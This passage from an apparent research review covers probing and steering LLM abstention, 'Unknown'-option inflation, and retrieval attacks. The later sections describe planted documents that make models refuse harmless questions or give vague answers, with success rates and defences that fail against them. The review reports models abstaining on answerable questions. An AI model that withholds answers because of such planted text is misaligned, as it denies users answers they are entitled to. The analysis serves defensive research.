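The score of 0.59 comes from one simple classifier, and a better text classifier might score higher, so Wagner's claim that it is a bound on what can be predicted from the surface of CREPE's questions is too strong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a stricter comparison on a related problem, predicting which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes of Llama 3.1 8B beat classifiers based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. The probes also beat classifiers that used sentence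 embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning.

To test how well probes predict whether a small model will refuse a question or confidently give a wrong answer, Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines that used the question's text and features such as its topic. The probe beat the baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe's advantage was 2.4 points, also within the noise. These tests concern what a model will do, not whether a question is answerable, but they show how much of a probe's apparent success can disappear when it is compared with a strong baseline.

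### Invented countries

A probe that has learned one dataset's vocabulary should fail on a dataset with different vocabulary. To test this, Wagner wrote unanswerable questions by asking ordinary factual questions about invented countries, and wrote the same kinds of questions about well-known real countries. The unanswerable ones share no wording or style with SelfAware's philosophical questions. A probe trained on SelfAware separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Wagner ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B.

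Probes trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 across all five models, only slightly below the 0.69 to 0.73 of probes trained on CREPE itself. This is the study's best evidence that the probes detect something more general than one dataset's vocabulary. The evidence would be stronger if Wagner had also reported how well a word-count classifier trained on SelfAware does on CREPE, because some words, such as "you" or "why", could be mildly useful in both datasets.

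The country questions have a different weakness. Invented names are unusual text, so a probe might respond to any unfamiliar name, including that of a real but obscure place. Gemma's confidence in its own answers already separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90.

In a related experiment, Wagner kept the question's form fixed and varied only the country, comparing famous countries with lesser-known ones such as Nauru and Comoros. Activation-based measures detected the countries that the model did not know reliably with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, while confidence reached at most 0.55. For capitals, the AUROC was still 0.96 on a subset where a measure of the countries' prominence could not predict the label. Fixed templates remove most word cues, but "unknown" here means the model is unreliable on the topic. The question about the capital has an answer, so this is evidence about knowledge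 more than about answerability.

Together, the transfer results make it unlikely that vocabulary explains everything, but they suggest that the general signal is moderate. A developer who saw only the probe's score of 0.98 on SelfAware would greatly overestimate how well it would work on users' questions.

### Telling a model to check the premise

On CREPE, none of the ways of asking the models worked as well as the probes. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which the probe had trained on. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76%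 of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its challenges did not help identify which premises were false.

Results improved when the probe decided which questions received the instruction. Wagner added it to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as least answerable:

| Questions with the added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false / sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false / sound premises challenged |
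|---|---|---|
| all | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| 35%, chosen at random | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| 35%, chosen by the probe | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

Wagner writes that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but precision normally means the share of challenges that are justified, and for Llama this rose from 56% to 75%. With CREPE's natural share of false premises, about a quarter, it would improve from 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would still target sound questions. The model must also identify what is wrong with the premise. When every question had the instruction, an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises.

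### Directions that separate answerable from unanswerable questions

The idea that models represent answerability goes back at least to Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three language models questions with passages from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions combine several facts. The models mostly answered the unanswerable questions. Even so, probes trained on 800 examples per dataset, using the last layer's activations for the first word of the reply, identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 75.5 to 90.4. (F1 in this section combines precision and recall for the labels and has nothing to do with word overlap.)

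These scores are less impressive for two reasons. First, the baseline was a probe of the model's first layer, which scored at most 48.4. This layer represents a single token before any context has reached it, so the baseline has no information about the question's vocabulary and is much easier to beat than word counts. Second, F1 depends on the mix of labels. About 69% of the test questions from Natural Questions were unanswerable, so labeling every question unanswerable would score 82, not far below the probes' 85.5 to 87.3. On SQuAD 2.0 the same approach would score 67, so the probes' 82.8 to 90.4 is a clear improvement.

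Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the information. They altered the activations of one model, Flan-UL2, just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. The model's own F1 at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. A probe alone can't provide this evidence, since a model may carry information that doesn't affect its output. The edit also affected answerable questions, lowering the share that the model answered exactly right from 87.1% to 82.0%.

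Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained probe with a difference between averages. For a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations $h$ over *M* unanswerable and *N* answerable examples and subtracted:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{\text{unanswerable}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{answerable}}$$

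This gives one candidate direction for every layer and position. To choose among them, they added each candidate to the model's activations on separate examples and measured how much more likely the model became to abstain. They had prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was insufficient, so they used the probability $p$ of that word's first token, "un", and chose the candidate with the highest average of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The chosen directions were all near the middle of the network. To classify a new question, they scaled the direction to length 1, took its dot product with the question's activations, and compared the result with a threshold.

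The tests used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the three datasets above and on RepLiQA, whose documents were written for the dataset and are not on the web. On the dataset used to find the direction, the direction's F1 averaged 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for trained probes. On the other datasets, the direction usually did better than the probes, except on MuSiQue.

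AUROC and accuracy can diverge when a direction ranks questions fairly well but its threshold doesn't suit the new dataset, as happened with MuSiQue. Llama's direction from SQuAD 2.0 identified 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but only 16.4% of the answerable ones, because nearly all the scores lay above the old threshold. After Lavi and colleagues chose a new threshold using labeled MuSiQue examples, it identified 76.7% of the unanswerable questions and 77.2% of the answerable ones. With new thresholds, directions from other datasets did only 2.6% worse on average than directions from the same dataset. But the new thresholds require labeled examples from the new dataset, and the trained probes did not get the same adjustment, so comparing the two methods favours the directions.

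Transfer between reading datasets also does not rule out every surface cue. The unanswerable examples in Natural Questions and MuSiQue replace the right paragraph with a similar one. The replacement probably shares fewer words with the question on average, and Sen and Saffari found that models use word overlap as a cue to answer. A direction that measured this overlap could work on several of these datasets, and counting the question's words would not reveal it. Overlap cannot explain transfer to SelfAware and CREPE, which have no passages. With new thresholds, the directions scored 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Wagner also found good results on SelfAware and weak ones on CREPE.

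### What happens when researchers add the direction

Lavi and colleagues then added the chosen direction to the activations at different strengths. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. When the researchers subtracted it at the same strength, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly affects abstention, which is expected because they selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable". But adding it at the highest strength made the models abstain on nearly all questions, answerable or not, so the direction could represent either "this question has no answer" or simply "do not answer".

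A difference between averages includes any other difference between the two sets of questions. If the unanswerable ones are more philosophical, the direction will partly reflect philosophical content. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reduced this problem with pairs of questions that differ only in the phrase that makes abstention right. For ambiguity, one pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out and when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. Only the second question has a single answer, since there are several films of that name. For missing knowledge, one pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. Subtraction then largely cancels the shared wording's contribution to the activations.

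They made the pairs by having a language model find the crucial phrase in an existing question and replace or remove it. After automatic checks, 1,199 ambiguity pairs and 767 knowledge pairs remained. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly with Qwen3-4B. Adding or subtracting the matched-pair directions changed the abstention rate more than directions from separately collected questions did, and random directions had no systematic effect. Irrelevant differences between datasets therefore seem to weaken a direction's effect. But the test questions were also matched pairs, which may have favored the matched-pair directions.

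Matched pairs do not remove every word cue either. A clear question often contains a year or another qualifier that its ambiguous counterpart lacks, so a word-count classifier could learn to treat years as a sign of clarity. Itai and colleagues do not report such a baseline. They found that the activations for ambiguous and clear questions overlapped heavily in the middle layers, where those for real and invented names were easier to separate. When paired questions share most of their words, ambiguity is apparently harder to detect from the activations than an unfamiliar name.

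If a direction represented only answerability, adding it should have little effect on a remark that asks for no information. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this with a direction derived from answerable and unanswerable questions in three datasets. They gave three models 50 conversational openers each. The models withheld a reply in 8% to 14% of cases without the direction, 64% to 90% with it, and 4% to 10% with a random direction of the same strength. The 64% was for Qwen3.5-9B and is probably an underestimate, since 13 of its 50 replies were malformed and counted as not withheld. Llama 3.1 normally responded to "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly remark, but with the direction added it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction captures a broader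 tendency to withhold responses.

Kazei's results suggest that some of these effects may be limited to how a reply begins. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the activations toward refusal made most confidently wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left originally correct answers intact. For that model, the direction seems to control whether a reply starts as a refusal, not the information the model has about the question.

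## Wording and documents that make language models withhold answers

Adding a direction to a model's activations requires access to its internals, but text alone can also make a model withhold an answer. Whoever writes the prompt can make the model abstain on an answerable question by offering "Unknown" as a possible reply. An outsider who can add to the documents that a system searches can do the same with a page that discourages answering.

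### An extra answer option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call the first effect "Abstention Inflation". They argue that models have learned to imitate the outward form of abstaining, so they tend to choose an "Unknown" option when one is available, even if they could answer. The study dates from July 2025, but the figures here come from a 2026 revision that tests newer models.

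The main experiment uses logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that the model must judge true or false. Ling and colleagues took 500 problems from each of two datasets, FLD, which a program generated, and FOLIO, which people wrote. Half the conclusions from each dataset were true and half were false, so every problem had an answer. The model judged each problem once with the labels "True" and "False", then again with a third label, "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO). The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

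| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
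| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. A partner company hosted the models on its own computers. Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones, so the figures may not hold for the models most people use.

In one FLD problem, the conclusion is "Kendra is presidential", and the wording is nonsense, so only the logic helps. One given fact is that Kendra is presidential if a certain greenbottle is "a thirstiness". When given two labels, GPT-5.4-nano deduced that an "eccentric" has two properties that make it "an adventure", that this gives it a further property, and that the greenbottle is therefore a thirstiness. It correctly answered "True". When given three labels, it found the same rule about Kendra but noted that no fact states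 that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, and it answered "Unknown", even though that statement follows from other facts. The extra option seems to have made the model stop looking for a proof too early.

### Random words as labels

The study's first claim is that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its wording. Ling and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know". When they used the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", abstention rates stayed within 6.2 points of the originals. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

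This control is weaker than it looks because the instruction changed along with the labels. With two labels, the model had to determine whether the conclusion was true or false. With three, it had to determine whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", even when the third label was a random word. A model given that instruction and the labels "True", "False" and "Cerulean" can infer that "Cerulean" means undetermined. A better control would keep the true-or-false instruction and add "Cerulean" only to the list of labels.

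The same change complicates another comparison. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions from four other datasets, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The instruction for those questions never mentioned an undetermined verdict. The models also found most of the questions easy, but that can explain at most part of the small drop. On LogiQA, a reasoning test, GPT-5.4-nano answered only 50.6% of the questions correctly, yet it chose "Unknown" for just 5.6%. Labeling the answers to the true/false problems with letters, as in ordinary multiple-choice questions, also made little difference to how often the models abstained.

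### When choosing "Unknown" is reasonable

A model that can abstain should arguably do so when unsure, and the table partly supports the view that these models did. Every model was more accurate on the problems it still answered than it had been on the full set. Adding the third label removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones per 100 problems. If the other answers stayed the same, the models had been right on about 57% of the problems they stopped answering, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate implies that they had known the answer to about 15% of those problems and guessed the rest.

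With these figures, offering the third label is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Ling and colleagues gave the models 600 undetermined problems. The models correctly chose the third label for 85.1% of them and would have got them all wrong without it. The third label therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 19% of the problems are undetermined.

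The second claim is that models deny an ability they have. When a model had abstained, Ling and colleagues continued the conversation and made it choose "True" or "False". It was then right 66.1% of the time. If it knew a share *a* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = 0.661$$

and *a* is about 0.32, twice the estimate above. However, the follow-up message also said that the problem could be solved and that the model should pay more attention, and it gave the model a second attempt. These could have improved its reasoning. The results also varied widely, from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, no better than guessing, is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. Ling and colleagues call this same combination the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had solved with two labels.

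They also asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult or because the information was insufficient. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, which was wrong because every problem had an answer. But the original instruction had defined the third label as "undetermined", so a model that gave this reason was only repeating its first answer. It had made a mistake about the facts rather than hidden an ability. The argument that abstaining is reasonable has a limit here too. A model can reasonably report that it cannot decide between "True" and "False", but "Unknown" in this task means that the facts do not settle the matter.

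### The evidence from reasoning and layers

The third claim is that the model's written reasoning and middle layers still hold the correct answer, but the later layers override it. Ling and colleagues used a small classifier to label each piece of reasoning as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or leaving it open. The classifier's label differed from the correct one for 34.4% of the reasoning with two labels and 37.0% with three, while the models' accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The reasoning thus seemed to degrade much less than the answers.

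On the problems where the models abstained, though, the classifier found the correct label in 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite label in 37.4%. We would expect such an even split if the reasoning favoured neither answer. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the follow-up conversations instead. In the Kendra problem, the reasoning itself went wrong once the third label was available.

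An example from Ling and colleagues shows how the classifier can mislead. The facts imply that a man called Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone", and the conclusion is that he is a thing and an iPhone. If "either ... or" rules out both, Jack is not a phone and the correct label is "False". GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". The classifier labelled this a contradiction of the conclusion, and Ling and colleagues agreed after checking it by hand. But the model had only argued that the conclusion was unproved, which is a reason to answer "Uncertain". With two labels, a model that treats every unproved conclusion as false gets this problem right without disproving anything. Some of the "ability" that disappears with a third label may come from correct answers reached this way.

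Ling and colleagues examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Offering "UNKNOWN" raised its probability mostly in the last eight of 33 layers. They did not test whether the middle layers favoured the correct label, and they say they infer this part of the claim.

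False abstention is not mainly due to chance, because models chose "Unknown" in all three repeat runs for 66.1% of the problems on which they had abstained. Models abstained more on problems with longer proofs, although the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, increased abstention in small models. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, each point of accuracy gained on FLD came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of false abstention. In the two largest, the gap between the tuned and untuned versions nearly closed, partly because the tuned models abstained less and partly because the untuned ones abstained more. The Olmo results also point to instruction tuning, since the probability of "UNKNOWN" rose most in the version trained on example replies.

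### Planted documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. If the public can add to the collection, as on a wiki or forum, an attacker can plant a document meant to stop the model from answering. The attack works only if the search returns that document and the model treats it as a reason not to answer.

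Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied documents that present answering a harmless question as dangerous or improper. These documents exploit the model's training to decline requests that could cause harm, without giving it any instructions. The model usually cannot check whether the supposed danger is real. Other documents may contain the answer but are unlikely to mention the invented danger, so they don't contradict it. The negation attack on older reading models, by contrast, needed a near-copy of the question.

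Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted document per question. They counted only questions that a model had answered without the planted document.

| Questions from | Answers withheld, range over nine models | Answers withheld, GPT-5.2 | Planted document retrieved, GPT-5.2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 61.6–81.2% | 76.3% | 82.4% |
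| MS MARCO (web searches) | 46.0–68.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA | 61.1–94.5% | 94.5% | 100% |

When the search returned the planted document, GPT-5.2 withheld its answer 93% to 97% of the time. GPT-5.2 classified 84.7% of the questions themselves as far from any risky topic.

A planted document can also push a useful one out of the search results, and abstaining could then be the right decision. To rule this out, Li, Wang and colleagues added to the Natural Questions search results every document known to contain the answer. GPT-5.2 still withheld 77.8% of its answers, and the other models withheld between 52.7% and 77.9%. For an older attack that plants five documents per question, the rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 42.8% to 3.7% in this test, so that attack had worked mainly by displacing the evidence.

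The researchers built the documents with the help of one model and used them unchanged on the others. The same documents tended to succeed or fail across models. Within each combination of model and dataset, results from the other eight models predicted whether a document would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.79. A classifier that used the words and two-word phrases in the question and document scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier had only 200 examples to learn from, but its score gives no sign that a few trigger words explain the attack.

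### Refusals that look like missing information

The prompt in these tests included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the retrieved documents did not contain the answer. Many of the withheld answers took that form, so the model appeared to be judging that the documents did not contain the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this by removing that instruction and changing nothing else.

| Questions from | "I don't know" replies under attack | Became explicit refusals |
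|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 65 | 64 |
| MS MARCO | 93 | 90 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 52 |

Explicit refusals made up 206 of the 212 replies after the change. Li, Wang and colleagues do not name the model in this test, but the success rates in the comparison just before it are GPT-5.2's. They conclude that the model was mostly refusing for protective reasons and that the words "I don't know" came from the prompt. A developer who thought such replies meant that documents were missing would search for those instead of the extra document that caused the refusals.

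The result would be firmer with a control that removed the same instruction for ordinary questions whose answers really are missing from the documents. If most of those replies also became "explicit refusals", the test would not separate the two causes. This could happen because the study's general criterion for a refusal includes any reply in which the model indicates that it is unable to answer, which could cover a reply that the information is missing. Two other results favour the researchers' reading. The models kept withholding answers when they had been given the evidence, and in five open models the planted documents shifted the activations towards those that harmful requests produce.

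### Vague answers

A planted document can also make a model reply at length without giving a definite answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues call this a soft failure in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026). Their documents make the answer seem disputed, incomplete or dependent on unstated conditions, and the model responds with background and caveats. In one case, the reply mentions the correct answer, Bass Lake, among invented alternatives.

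A count of refusals would miss such replies, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score the usefulness of each reply from 1 to 5. They counted scores from 2.0 to 3.5 as soft failures and lower scores as refusals. They used up to 100 questions from each of three datasets, keeping only those whose replies scored at least 4 without the attack. They also let the search return one extra document, so that the planted one would not displace any others.

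With Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, models from 2023, 80% to 98% of replies became soft failures and at most 14.5% became refusals. Soft failure rates were mostly lower for newer models, at 44% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 41% to 77% for Qwen3-4B, although the rate for Llama 3 8B was 79% to 100%. Documents built against Llama 2 7B and used unchanged on other models caused soft failures in 67% of GPT-4.1 mini's replies and 47% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

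The attack used GPT-4.1 mini's scores to improve the documents, so the rate measured with those scores may be too high. In a check on one setting, four different judges put the rate between 81% and 91%, compared with 97% in the main results. Human raters agreed closely with GPT-4.1 mini on a sample of 50 replies per dataset.

Hedging is also easier to defend than refusing, since a careful reader might well mention that one document says the sources disagree. The error is to let that unsupported claim outweigh the documents that give the answer. A better reply would state the answer, cite the documents that support it and mention the one that disputes it.

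### Defences and their costs

Li, Wang and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still withheld its answer.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| remove retrieved documents that seem to contain instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
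| remove retrieved documents of low relevance | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| check whether the documents support the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| screen new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| screen new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

None of the defenses worked well on all three datasets. Filters for hidden instructions stop attacks that contain instructions. One such attack made GPT-5.2 withhold 87.7% of its HotpotQA answers, and screening new documents reduced this to zero. Documents that only describe a danger mostly get past these filters. Checking whether the documents support a refusal fails because the planted document does support it.

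The defences also have drawbacks. The researchers set the two screening classifiers to reject about 5% of genuine passages. Filtering the retrieved documents can discard useful evidence and keep the planted document, which may be why the attack's success rate rose slightly in some cases. Checking each refusal takes another call to a large model. The comparison does not include accuracy on unattacked questions, which a developer would need to weigh these drawbacks. A prompt that puts more stress on safety is also an unreliable defence, since it lowered the attack's success rate for some models but raised it from 61.6% to 81.0% for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

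Zhang and colleagues tried to detect their planted documents by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The AUROC was 0.55 on Natural Questions and 0.76 on HotpotQA. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, it was 0.20, because the planted documents were easier to predict than the genuine ones. Reversing the filter to remove low-perplexity documents would also remove some of the most fluent genuine ones. Retrieving more documents did not weaken the attack; for Mistral 7B, the soft-failure rate rose from 86% with four documents to 92% with ten. Three methods that check answers against their sources did not stop the attack either, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the methods' focus on invented facts and open refusals. They suggest that stricter control over who can add documents would reduce the risk, but a system that relies on public contributions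 would lose some of its material.

### What abstention benchmarks count

Most abstention benchmarks mainly test for the opposite error, answering a question that has no answer. AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues, covers unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. They found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. A model can improve on one error without improving on the other, so this is consistent with the finding that larger Gemma models resisted the "Unknown" label. Ling and colleagues similarly argue that training can teach models to abstain too little on unanswerable questions and too much on answerable ones.

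AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions. In a sample of 8,220 prompts that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) drew from it, 44.7% were unanswerable. But AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, with no separate class for answerable questions that are too hard for the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) addresses this by identifying whether a particular model cannot answer because of a fault in the question or because of the model's own limits. This distinction may be hard for models to draw, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's responses to concepts that do not exist are a good predictor of its responses to real but rare ones.

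Other tests control more closely what makes a question unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes a single example from a solvable language puzzle to make an unanswerable version. In one of Madhusudhan and colleagues' two collections of image questions, models recognised 86.4% of the cases with missing evidence but only 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, too, can have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain, the reverse of what Ling and colleagues describe.

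The newest models have been tested on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it was wrong on about 24% and withheld an answer on about 9%. The newest models give far fewer wrong answers relative to right ones, but abstaining on a recall question requires a model to judge its own knowledge, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can tell when a document lacks the answer.

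A more direct test would use pairs of passages, one with the answer and one without, and ask each question with and without an "Unknown" option. A model that judges answerability well should change its reply when the passage no longer contains the answer, but rarely when only the "Unknown" option is missing.
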